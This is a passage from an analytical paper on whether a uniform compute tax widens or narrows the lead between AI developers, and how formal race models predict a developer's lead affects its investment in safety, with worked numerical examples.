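where σ (sigma) is the scale that determines how large a gap must be to matter. Their model has no compute price or tax. It measures the gap in capability, which combines computing power with research progress and national income.

If we put the gap in compute into this formula and set σ to 10 units, the tax helps the laggard. Before the tax, the leader has 21 units and the laggard has 9, so the gap is 12 and the leader wins about 77 percent of the time. If both developers keep their spending fixed, the 50 percent tax reduces the gap to 8 and the leader's chance of winning to about 69 percent. The gap narrows because each developer loses a third of its compute, which is 7 units for the leader and 3 for the laggard.

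The leader might spend more to defend its position. If the prize is worth $100 billion and the laggard still spends all its $9 billion, the leader does best by buying 29.6 units of compute without the tax and 20.9 with it. Its spending rises from $29.6 billion to $31.4 billion, but its chance of winning still falls from 89 percent to 82 percent.

However, a tax that narrows the gap in compute may leave the gap in capability unchanged. Suppose capability rises by a fixed number of points with each doubling of compute, as in the estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues. At 4.5 points per doubling, a developer with 21 units of compute is about 5.5 points ahead of one with 9. If the tax reduces them to 14 and 6 units, the lead is still about 5.5 points, so the odds stay the same. Putting the logarithm of compute into Roussel and colleagues' formula turns it back into the ratio formula, with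 β equal to 1/σ. The tax helps the laggard only if the odds depend on the absolute difference in compute.

### Chips the leader already owns

A tax on new purchases does not apply to chips a developer already has. Suppose the leader owns 9 units before the tax begins, and the leader and its rival again spend fixed budgets of $21 billion and $9 billion on new ones. Without the tax, the leader ends up with 30 units and the rival with 9. With a 50 percent tax, the leader has 23 units, 9 old and 14 new, and the rival has 6. The gap narrows from 21 units to 17, but the ratio rises from 3.3 to 3.8, so under the ratio formula with β = 1 the leader's chance of winning rises from 77 percent to 79 percent.

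This result depends on the leader always spending its whole budget. If it can choose how much to spend, it wants 21 units in total without the tax and 14 with it, as in the first contest, so it buys 12 new units without the tax and 5 with it. Its chance of winning is 70 percent either way. The old chips only save it money, $9 billion without the tax and $13.5 billion with it, because the tax makes replacing them cost half as much again.

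A large enough stock does change the odds. If the leader already owns 18 units, it has more than the 14 it would want at the taxed price, so it buys nothing and wins 75 percent of the time. But if it can sell chips at the taxed price, it will sell 4 units and the odds return to 70 percent.

An untaxed stock of chips helps a laggard more when it is short of cash. Suppose the laggard already owns 3 units and has $6 billion to spend, while the leader owns none. Without the tax, the laggard buys 6 more units, for a total of 9, and has a 30 percent chance of winning. With the tax, it can buy only 4 more, for a total of 7. The leader's best response is then to buy 14.6 units, which gives the laggard a 32 percent chance. The effect of the tax therefore depends on who owns the untaxed chips and whether that developer can afford to buy more.

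### When the prize or the budget changes

A winner needs compute to run its model for customers, so a compute tax may also make winning less valuable. In the first contest, suppose the prize falls from $100 billion to $81 billion. The leader's best choice is now to spend √(81 × 9) − 9, or $18 billion, while the laggard still spends all its $9 billion. After the 50 percent tax, the leader gets 12 units of compute and the laggard gets 6, so the leader's chance of winning falls from 70 percent to 67 percent. The laggard's chance rises because the smaller prize makes the leader spend less, while the laggard still wants to spend more than it has.

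The tax may instead cause investors to withdraw from the laggard. If the laggard's budget falls from $9 billion to $4 billion and the prize stays at $100 billion, the leader cuts its own spending to $16 billion because it faces a weaker rival, yet wins 80 percent of the time. If the prize also falls to $81 billion, the leader spends $14 billion and wins 78 percent of the time. In this example, the laggard's loss of funding raises the leader's chance of winning by more than the smaller prize lowers it.

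### Competing for customers

Developers also compete in selling access to their models, and there a uniform tax can help the leader even if nobody is short of cash. In Cournot competition, named after the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, each firm decides how much to sell while taking its rival's sales as given, and the price depends on the total. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output. If the firms' costs per unit of output are *c*₁ and *c*₂, the leader sells

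(100 − 2*c*₁ + *c*₂) / 3,

and the laggard sells the same with the two costs swapped. With costs of 10 and 40, they sell 40 units and 10, and the price is 50.

Suppose each unit of output uses the same amount of compute, whichever firm produces it, and a tax adds 15 to its cost. The price rises by only 10, to 60, so both firms lose 5 of their profit per unit and cut their output by 5. The leader's output falls from 40 units to 35, and the laggard's from 10 to 5. The gap is still 30 units, but the leader has lost an eighth of its output and the laggard half, so the leader's share of sales rises from 80 percent to 87.5 percent. A tax of 30 per unit would drive the laggard out of the market.

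The laggard may have higher costs because its model needs four times as much compute for the same output. If compute is the firms' only cost, a 25 percent tax then adds 2.5 to the leader's unit cost and 10 to the laggard's.

| | Leader's output | Laggard's output | Leader's share | Leader's profit | Laggard's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 40 | 10 | 80% | 1,600 | 100 |
| Tax adds 15 to both costs | 35 | 5 | 87.5% | 1,225 | 25 |
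| 25 percent tax, laggard uses four times the compute | 41.7 | 4.2 | 90.9% | 1,736 | 17 |

In the last row, the tax increases the leader's output and profit. In the row above it, the laggard loses three quarters of its profit and the leader loses less than a quarter. A laggard that relies on profits to train its next model would then have less money for the next race. The tax could therefore create, through the sales market, a cash constraint that didn't exist before.

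### Raising rivals' costs

A leader that gains from a tax has a reason to support it. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) analyses how a firm can profit from making its competitors' production more expensive. In its model, a dominant firm sets the price, and a fringe of small firms each produce until their marginal cost reaches that price. When the fringe's marginal costs rise, it supplies less, and the dominant firm can charge more for the same output. Salop and Scheffman showed that the dominant firm's profit rises if the price it can charge for its original output increases by more than its own average cost.

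In the Cournot results also, the leader gains when the price rises by more than its unit cost. In the last row of the table, the price rises by 4.2 and the leader's unit cost by only 2.5, so the leader gains. When the tax adds 15 to both firms' unit costs, the price rises by only 10, so the leader loses.

Salop and Scheffman contrasted raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up. A firm can raise rivals' costs without having more money than they do or sacrificing profits at first, and the strategy can be profitable even if no rival leaves the market. A leader could therefore benefit from a compute tax even if it isn't richer than its rivals.

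Their examples include an industry-wide wage, which works much like a uniform tax. It comes from a case in which the trustees of the mineworkers' union's welfare fund sued the partners in a coal company for royalties under a 1950 wage agreement. The partners responded by accusing the union and some large coal companies of conspiring to monopolise the industry, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965). The alleged conspiracy included an agreement to apply one standard contract to all mines, with no concessions to small operators in Kentucky and Tennessee, according to an earlier appeal, *Pennington v. United Mine Workers of America*. The large companies had allegedly agreed not to resist wage increases as long as they could offset them with higher productivity.

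According to Salop and Scheffman's summary, Williamson argued in *Wage Rates as a Barrier to Entry* (1968) that the common wage raised costs more for the small mines, which relied heavily on labour, than for the large ones, which relied more on machinery. A compute tax would similarly raise costs more for a laggard that needs more compute than the leader to produce the same output. But if the leader is the heavier user, for instance because its models are larger, the tax would raise the leader's costs more.

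The leader can also gain when the tax costs both developers the same amount. Hviid and Olczak (2015) prove in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that a firm can gain by raising its own and its rivals' fixed costs (those that don't depend on output) by the same amount, if the increase is just large enough to drive out a competitor. They note that an equal increase in costs that rise with output typically doesn't benefit the firm that causes it. Their general proof assumes that the firms are otherwise identical, that a firm can avoid the fixed cost by leaving the market, and that each new entrant reduces every firm's profit by less than the previous one did, which is true of most standard models.

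Training a model is closer to a fixed cost, since a developer pays for it before serving any customers. In the untaxed Cournot example, the leader earns 1,600 and the laggard 100. If each must first spend 80 on training, a 50 percent tax on training compute raises this to 120. That is more than the laggard would earn, so it leaves the market. The leader becomes a monopolist, and its profit after training costs rises from 1,520 to 1,905, even though it pays the same tax the laggard would have paid. The laggard leaves only if it hasn't yet paid for its training run. If it has, it can't recover the money by leaving, and may as well stay until it needs a new model.

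Even identical firms may gain from higher costs. *Rent Increasing Costs* (Langenfeld and Morris, 1990) models a competitive industry whose members can agree on rules that make additional output more expensive. In its example, 76 firms break even at a price of 62. If they make their marginal costs rise more steeply, the price goes up to 75 and each firm earns a profit of about 11, until new firms enter and compete it away. However, a cost increase that is the same for every unit reduces their profits. A flat compute tax is closer to this uniform increase, while a tax with higher rates on larger purchases might raise profits as in the example.

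### Races that depend on outside investors

In the contests above, a budget limits how much a developer can buy but doesn't affect how hard it works. *Cash Breeds Success* (Schroth and Szalay, 2010) studies patent races in which a firm's budget affects both. Each firm pays a fixed cost to enter, then chooses how much effort to put into research. More effort makes an early discovery more likely, with diminishing returns. A firm that can't cover the entry cost from its own wealth needs an investor, who can't check how much effort the firm makes.

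If the firm can't guarantee repayment in every outcome, the best contract gives the investor all the firm's profits until someone makes the discovery. After that, the investor still gets all the profits if a rival wins, but only a share if the firm wins. The more the firm has borrowed, the larger this share must be, so the firm has less to gain from winning and puts in less effort. If its rivals are working hard enough, the investor may be unable to break even on any terms, in which case the firm can't enter.

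Schroth and Szalay proved that, in a stable two-firm race, a firm that depends on an investor in this way becomes more likely to win as its wealth increases. Its rival also works harder in response, but not enough to cancel the advantage. Once the firm is rich enough to repay its investor whatever happens, extra wealth has no effect. They proved a similar result for one poor firm racing against several rich ones, but only conjectured that it holds for any number of firms with any mixture of wealth.

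The model contains no tax, but we can treat one as an increase in the entry cost. Suppose a training run costs $10 billion, the laggard has $8 billion and the leader has $50 billion. A 25 percent tax raises the cost to $12.5 billion. The laggard must now raise $4.5 billion from investors instead of $2 billion, while the leader still needs no outside money. In Schroth and Szalay's equations, only the difference between the entry cost and the firm's wealth affects its effort, so the tax has the same effect on the laggard as losing $2.5 billion of its own money. If the laggard wasn't already rich enough to guarantee repayment, its effort and its chance of winning both fall. The leader pays the same tax, but its incentive to work doesn't change. A uniform tax therefore favours the richer firm here, unlike in the first contest.

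Schroth and Szalay tested their prediction on US drug patents awarded between 1975 and 1999. They estimated how each firm's cash, total assets and past patents affected its chance of winning, adjusting for the fact that firms choose how much cash to hold. In races for the most cited patents of 1995 to 1999, a firm won 8 percent of the time on average. Raising its cash by one standard deviation (a measure of how much cash varied between firms) raised that chance by 4.7 percentage points. A similar increase in total assets roughly doubled its chance of winning.

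These estimates support the idea that money matters in research races, but they compare firms with different amounts of cash and don't show what happens when everyone's costs rise. Patent records name only the winner, so Schroth and Szalay had to infer who else was competing. For each patent, they chose four firms whose earlier work it cited and ten others that were likely to win according to their model. Their data covered only publicly traded companies, so they couldn't test their expectation that financing limits matter even more for private firms and start-ups.

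## Whether a larger lead makes a developer more cautious

A uniform tax can widen or narrow the lead, depending mainly on how strongly the leader reacts to the price. The effect on safety then depends on how a developer's caution changes with its position in the race, and several formal models give conflicting answers about this.

### A lead as room for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the AI causes a disaster that harms everyone, so a winner with a safety of 0.4 has a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster.

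A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e*, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, measures how much a team dislikes losing. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two developers know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by choosing a safety just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It will therefore hold back only if

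*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, and so *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible while still winning, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ is at least *e*.

If *e* = 0.5 and the gap is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To win, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.2, the same as it gets by letting the leader win. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the laggard could win with a safety level of almost 0.3, and its expected payoff would also be almost 0.3, compared with 0.25 if it let the leader win. Gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 give safety levels of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so each additional 0.1 of lead reduces the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points.

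In the earlier example, the leader has 100 units of compute and the laggard has 20. Suppose this puts the leader 0.2 ahead in capability. A 25 percent tax cuts the laggard's compute to 16 units, and the leader's cut depends on its elasticity. The table shows the leader's safety under two assumptions about how compute produces capability.

| Leader's elasticity | Safety if capability is proportional to compute | Safety if capability follows the logarithm of compute |
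|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

When the leader's elasticity is 1, both developers lose a fifth of their compute and the ratio stays at five to one. If capability is proportional to compute, the capability gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.16 and the leader's safety falls from 0.40 to 0.32. If capability follows the logarithm of compute, neither the gap nor the leader's safety changes. At an elasticity of 0.3, the same tax makes the leader slightly less careful if capability is proportional to compute, but more careful if it is logarithmic.

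The drop to 0.32 also depends on the model's assumption that full safety lowers a developer's capability by one point, however much compute it has. When everyone's capability shrinks, skimping on safety becomes a relatively better way to get ahead. Armstrong and colleagues found that this raises the risk whatever the teams know about each other. But if safety took a fixed share of a developer's compute, cutting both developers' compute by a fifth would leave the leader's choice unchanged.

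### How much a small lead counts

The leader can use its lead in this way only if it knows how large the lead is. Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know their own capability but not their rivals'. With two such teams, each team's safety is its own capability divided by 1 + *e*, up to a maximum of 1. This formula doesn't include the gap between them, so a tax that weakened only the laggard would not affect the leader's safety.

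The result also assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect who wins. They calculate the leader's chance of winning, *P*, by applying Roussel and colleagues' formula to the difference in scores, with the decisiveness of the race, *m*, in place of 1/σ. When *m* is small, a developer with a lower score still has a good chance of winning. As *m* grows without limit, the higher score always wins, as in the first model.

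Raising safety slightly makes a victory worth more but also less likely. If the developers know each other's capabilities, these two effects balance when

*s*₁ − (1 − *e*)*s*₂ = 1/(*m*(1 − *P*)) and *s*₂ − (1 − *e*)*s*₁ = 1/(*mP*),

where *s*₁ is the leader's safety and *s*₂ is the laggard's. The left side of each equation is what a developer gains if it wins instead of its rival. For two level developers, the solution is a safety of 2/(*me*), up to a maximum of 1. The table gives solutions for *e* = 0.5, derived here from the payoffs in the model.

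| Decisiveness | Safety of level rivals | Chance of disaster | Leader's safety, gap of 0.2 | Laggard's safety, gap of 0.2 | Chance of disaster, gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.91 | 3.5% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 60% | 0.53 | 0.41 | 51% |
| 20 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.38 | 0.25 | 64% |
| No limit | 0 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 60% |

In the last three rows, a lead makes the race safer, and the effect is largest where small leads are decisive. When luck matters more, the tax also has less effect on the leader's safety. At a decisiveness of 10, shrinking the gap from 0.2 to 0.16 reduces that safety only from 0.53 to 0.49.

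In the first row, a lead makes the race more dangerous. Two evenly matched developers would both be fully safe, because reducing safety hardly improves their chances of winning. A developer that is 0.2 behind gives up some safety to catch up, and it still wins 39 percent of the time.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that learning about each other's capabilities can affect risk in two ways. Developers may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or learn that they are close and sharply reduce safety. The second effect dominates only in very decisive races. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the same work, gives an example with an enmity of 0.9, in which public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6.

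The loser's safety may matter too, since a developer that loses the race can still release a dangerous model. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that races become more dangerous as the loser's choices matter more. In their account, losers tend to be laggards that have cut corners, and each developer relies on the other to provide safety. In the last row of the table, the laggard's safety is only half the leader's, so looking at the leader alone would make the race seem safer than it is.

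### The laggard's gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, examines when a laggard takes dangerous risks. In its model, two states race to deploy a new technology. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge. In every period, it has some chance of moving up a level, and it decides whether to deploy or wait. If it deploys, it can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that it understands better and that is less likely to cause a disaster. At the third level, the technology is safe and always works.

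A simplified example shows why a laggard might not wait. Suppose it will certainly lose if it does nothing, which costs it *e*, while a disaster costs it 1. If it deploys now, it has a 30 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. Otherwise, the attempt fails harmlessly and it loses anyway. Its expected loss is 0.2 + 0.5*e* if it gambles and *e* if it waits, so it gambles if *e* is above 0.4. More generally, with a chance *w* of winning and a chance *d* of disaster, it gambles if

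*e* > *d* / (*w* + *d*).

If the laggard is so far behind that its chance of winning is just 5 percent, it gambles only if its enmity, *e*, is above 0.8. A laggard with an enmity of 0.6 would therefore take the risk in the first case but give up in this one.

If the laggard catches up, it understands the technology better and can deploy something just as powerful at a lower risk. Two level rivals that both deploy cautiously may therefore be less dangerous than a leader with a desperate rival. Stafford and colleagues proved that this depends on the product of two quantities, enmity and the chance that an attempt with basic technology ends the race. When the product is large enough, the level rivals are less dangerous. When it is somewhat lower, the laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. When it is very low, neither situation carries any risk.

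The proof requires that the cautious version has a low risk, that the most powerful version has a moderate risk, and that knowledge advances either slowly enough or quickly enough. When the model has several equilibria (sets of choices that neither side would gain by changing alone), Stafford and colleagues compare the safest ones, so an actual race could be more dangerous in either situation.

A lead doesn't guarantee caution in this model, because the leader may deploy a riskier version to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster. The leader can't stop the laggard from deploying, whereas in the first model it could prevent the laggard's gamble by choosing a safety level low enough to make undercutting unattractive.

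Stafford and colleagues describe knowledge as the source of capability, but they note that access to powerful hardware probably works much the same way. If so, the effect of a tax depends on where the laggard starts. Falling slightly behind could lead a hostile rival that had been level with the leader to take bigger risks, while falling further behind could lead a rival already taking those risks to give up. They discuss both helping a laggard catch up and helping a leader get further ahead, but warn against treating either as a general policy. Reducing the enmity between rivals may work better.

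A leader might also offer the laggard something in return for not racing. Stafford and Trager (2022) analyze future technology races and take the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. Under the treaty, nuclear states share civilian technology with states that promise not to seek nuclear weapons.

The size of the lead could determine whether such a deal is possible, because a leader that shares its knowledge has a smaller lead if the laggard breaks its promise. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with *e* = 0.5, a leader that starts 0.2 ahead and gives away half its lead would have a safety of 0.2 if the race resumed, down from 0.4 before the deal. A leader that starts 1 ahead could give away half its lead and still be fully safe.

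### When a wider lead makes the leader race on

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down so safety research can catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms would do this without government intervention.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of safety research, rises at a constant speed *g* that is slower than racing. There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and would end both firms' profits. As the leader moves further above the threshold, the risk stays the same or rises. If the leader pauses while above the threshold, its existing model stays risky until the threshold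 catches up with it.

A firm's profit grows at rate *a* as its own capability rises and shrinks at a lower rate, *b*, as its rival's capability rises. Fudenberg and Koh focus on strategies that depend only on the current capabilities and the threshold, and compare two of them. In the first, both firms always race. In the second, which they call pacing, the laggard races until it catches up. The leader may race at first, but at some chosen point it pauses until either the threshold or its rival reaches it. If the threshold arrives first, the leader advances along with it while the laggard closes the gap. Once the firms are level, they wait for the threshold if necessary and then advance with it together. (If they are level but too far above the threshold, waiting costs too much and they race.)

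Which strategies can last depends on the effective hazard, *h*. This is the constant risk of disaster per unit of time at which racing from the threshold would be worth the same as under the actual risk.

| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) | Racing, but not permanent pacing by level firms at the threshold |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
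| Above (1 − *g*)*a* | Pacing, but not racing |

If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*). When the hazard is lower than this, each firm does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)*a*, is the growth a leader gives up by slowing down when its rival always races. Slowing down also lets the leader avoid the hazard for a while, so it does better by slowing down if the hazard is above this cutoff.

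Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which *a* = 2, *b* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and future profits are discounted at a rate of 3. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, so either strategy can last. The leader starts at the threshold and is 0.1 ahead. Racing is worth 0.3448 per unit of its current profit, compared with 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up and both then race. The leader therefore prefers to race against a rival that will never slow down.

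If the rival will join it in pacing once they are level, the formulas in the paper make slowing down worth 0.370, and the leader prefers to wait. This can change if its lead is wider:

| Gap | Value of pacing at once | Value of racing forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.345 |
| 0.2 | 0.353 | 0.345 |
| 0.3 | 0.344 | 0.345 |
| 0.4 | 0.339 | 0.345 |

Slowing down benefits the leader because it leads to a period in which both firms hold back, but the wider the gap, the longer the leader must wait for that period to begin. Racing is worth the same multiple of the leader's current profit whatever the gap, because a rival going at the same speed never catches up. In the example, a leader more than about 0.29 ahead would rather race forever than slow down at once.

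Fudenberg and Koh prove a general version of this result in their appendix. When the firms follow the pacing strategy, a wider gap can make a pausing leader race, but it never makes a racing leader pause. The exception is when the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, in which case a leader exactly at the threshold advances however large its lead.

Development has no direct cost in this model, so a compute tax could affect the outcome only by changing the starting gap. A tax that widened the gap could make the leader race when it would otherwise have paused, and one that narrowed it could do the opposite. Both effects are the reverse of those in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

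A tax might also slow both firms down. Suppose it reduces their top speed from 1 to 0.8, and the risk above the threshold is constant at 0.9. The cutoffs become (0.8 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.3 and (0.8 − 0.5) × 2 = 0.6. The risk is now above both, so racing can no longer last, even if the gap between the firms hasn't changed. If the tax also slows safety research by a fifth, the cutoffs are 0.4 and 0.8, and the risk is still above both. A uniform tax could therefore make developers more careful without changing the lead.

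Pacing also requires firms to notice when a rival speeds up. If a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until deployment, the firm can build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing is harder to sustain when firms take longer to notice that a rival has sped up, so firms may benefit from letting outside evaluators report on their unreleased models. More information supports caution here, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model it can lead close rivals to cut corners on safety.

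### When a laggard leaves the race

A tax could drive a laggard out. In a two-developer version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader would then have no rival and would choose full safety. With more developers, the leader becomes safer only if its closest rival leaves. Suppose three developers have capabilities of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, and *e* is 0.5. The leader's safety is 0.4 because its closest rival is 0.2 behind. If that rival leaves, the gap grows to 0.5 and the leader can be fully safe, but its safety stays at 0.4 if the weakest developer leaves instead. A tax that drives out only the poorest developer may therefore do nothing for safety.

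The number of developers has a more direct effect in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which models firms that divide scarce resources between reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) quickly and making it safe. AGI means AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. A laggard's exit would therefore tend to make the race safer if the remaining firms took over its resources.

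But a tax also leaves each remaining firm with fewer resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that the effect depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, but above it they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

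Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each can spend more on safety as well as on capability. A compute tax takes resources away, so it would increase the risk in a market with few firms and reduce it in a market with many. If the tax also drives a firm out of a small market, that exit would lower the risk while the loss of resources raises it. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which a tax alone would not do.

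Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions about profit suggest that a rival's exit could make the leader less careful. They did not study this case, but we can calculate it using a constant risk of 0.9 and the other numbers from their example. Two firms tied at the threshold each get 0.40 from pacing together and 0.345 from racing. If one stops developing for good, the other gets 0.50 from pacing and 0.53 from racing, so it races. The remaining firm keeps its whole gain from advancing, part of which it would lose if its rival advanced too. It would hold back only if the risk were above 1.

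Stafford and colleagues expect corner-cutting to peak around the point where a race stops being competitive, though they did not model a race that ends when one side gives up. If they are right, a tax that nearly drives out a laggard could be worse for safety than either no tax or a much higher one.

Having fewer developers may also have drawbacks besides any loss of caution. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci found in *AI Safety and Competition* (2026) that competition can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but also that too few firms may enter because each waits to learn from the others' experiments. If a tax removes firms that would have tested different approaches, the remaining firms may have fewer experiments to learn from.

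### Why the models disagree

The models differ mainly in what a leader gains by being careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only one developer wins, and being careful makes the leader's victory safer. A large lead lets the leader spend more on safety without losing. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model gives a similar result when small leads are decisive. Under these conditions, a tax that widens the lead should make the leader more careful, provided it knows how far ahead it is.

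In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can also gain the rival's cooperation by slowing down. That cooperation is worth less if the rival will take a long time to catch up, so a wider lead can make the leader less careful. However, a high enough risk gives the leader a reason to slow down even without that cooperation.

Stafford and colleagues find that a wider lead can also be dangerous because the laggard can still win by taking a risk. Weakening the laggard helps only if it becomes too weak to try. This explains why a lead raised the risk in the least decisive race in the earlier table.

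AI developers release new models repeatedly and can respond to each other, so their competition is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's race than to a contest with a single winner. But in their race, safety improves at a fixed rate, whatever the firms do. A real leader can also use its lead for testing and safety research, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A wider lead would give it more time for safety work but less reason to wait for its rival, and none of these models shows which effect would be larger.

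## Computed models of compute prices and racing

None of the safety models discussed so far includes a price for compute, so in them a tax could affect caution only by changing the lead or the developers' speed and resources. Jensen and colleagues include a price in their model of the race, in which developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A higher price can change both how much they buy and how they divide it.

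### A race in which developers buy safety

Suppose a developer uses *X*ₚ units of compute on performance and *X*ₛ units on safety. Its performance *p* and safety *s* are

*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β and *s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α × *p*^(−θ).

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α (alpha) and β set how quickly the returns diminish. The last parameter, θ (theta), measures how much harder it is to make a better-performing system safe. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the safety a given amount of compute produces, and if θ is 0, performance has no effect on it. θ could be negative for products like self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe.

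A developer's safety, *s*, is its odds of avoiding a disaster, so its chance of avoiding one is *s*/(1 + *s*). A developer with a safety of 4 has an 80 percent chance. Jensen and colleagues combine the developers' risks in two ways. In the first, every developer can cause a disaster, so if two developers each have an 80 percent chance of avoiding one, the chance that both do is 64 percent. In the second, only the winner can cause a disaster.

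A developer's chance of winning, *q*, is its share of total performance. The prize is worth 1, a disaster costs each developer *d*, and compute costs *r* per unit. If σ is the chance that nobody causes a disaster, a developer's expected payoff under the first rule is

σ*q* − (1 − σ)*d* − *r*(*X*ₛ + *X*ₚ).

Under this rule, each developer's caution also benefits its rivals. Jensen gives a simple example in *Safety and performance with competing managers*. Two firms can each earn 1 safely, or triple their payoff by taking a risk that has a 50 percent chance of leaving both with nothing. If both take the risk, each has an expected payoff of 0.75, which is less than the safe payoff. If only one takes it, that firm's expected payoff is 1.5 and its rival's is 0.5. Each firm therefore does better by taking the risk, whatever the other does.

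The full model has no neat algebraic solution, so Jensen and colleagues solved it by computer. Their program starts with a guess about what each developer buys, then repeatedly replaces each developer's purchases with the best response to its rivals' previous purchases until nothing changes. This process could fail to settle, though they report that it works well in practice. They checked their claims at a finite number of parameter values, so the claims describe patterns in the model's behaviour and are not proven theorems.

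### Raising the price for everyone

They first claim that, when developers are identical, a higher common price makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ > α/β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, which puts the cutoff for θ at 1, and a tax leads every developer to cut both uses of compute by a fifth. Performance falls by about 11 percent. The cut in safety compute would also lower *s* by 11 percent if performance stayed the same, but weaker systems are easier to make safe. If θ is 2, this second effect outweighs the first and the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 12 percent, while if θ is 0.5, the odds fall by 5 percent.

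Nobody knows the real value of θ. Jensen and colleagues cite some evidence that safety improves with compute in roughly the same way as performance, but note that there is far less research on safety.

The claim covers only identical developers. To see what a uniform tax does to unequal ones, we can rewrite the model in terms of money, as with the first contest earlier. If both developers have the same β, the price again cancels out of their chances of winning. It remains in the formula for safety, where a tax at rate *t* multiplies the safety that any given spending buys by

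(1 + *t*)^(θβ − α).

The tax therefore has the same effect as making safety research more productive for everyone if θ is above α/β, and less productive if θ is below it. This still holds when the laggard has a fixed budget, provided the tax doesn't change that budget. If θ equals α/β, the tax changes neither the developers' spending nor the risk.

Jensen and colleagues did not study developers with fixed budgets, but we can solve their equations for an example. Suppose α and β are 0.5, *A* is 10, *B* is 1, compute costs 1 per unit, the loss from a disaster equals the value of the prize, and either developer can cause a disaster. In the last two columns, the laggard can spend only 4 percent of the prize's value, less than half of what it would like to spend.

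| θ | Equal finance, no tax | Equal finance, 25% tax | Laggard short of cash, no tax | Laggard short of cash, 25% tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 72.4% | 71.5% | 70.7% |
| 1 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| 1.5 | 89.1% | 89.4% | 89.8% | 90.1% |

The figures are the chances of avoiding a disaster. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because the levels depend on the units used for performance. The tax moves the chance by less than one percentage point in every case, and in the same direction whether or not the laggard is short of cash. It barely affects the richer developer's chance of winning, which is between 59 and 64 percent depending on θ.

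### A lower price for one developer

Jensen and colleagues also let the price differ between developers. Their second claim is that a large enough discount for one developer brings the chance of a safe outcome as close to 100 percent as desired, provided a disaster would harm the developers. The discounted developer's rivals become practically unable to compete, so it can spend its cheap compute on safety. But unless θ is low, a small discount reduces the chance of a safe outcome. Jensen explains in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the paper, that a small advantage can be especially dangerous because the laggard may sacrifice safety to catch up.

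This result requires a prize of fixed size. A developer that also valued better performance for its own sake might keep trying to improve it after its rivals had fallen away.

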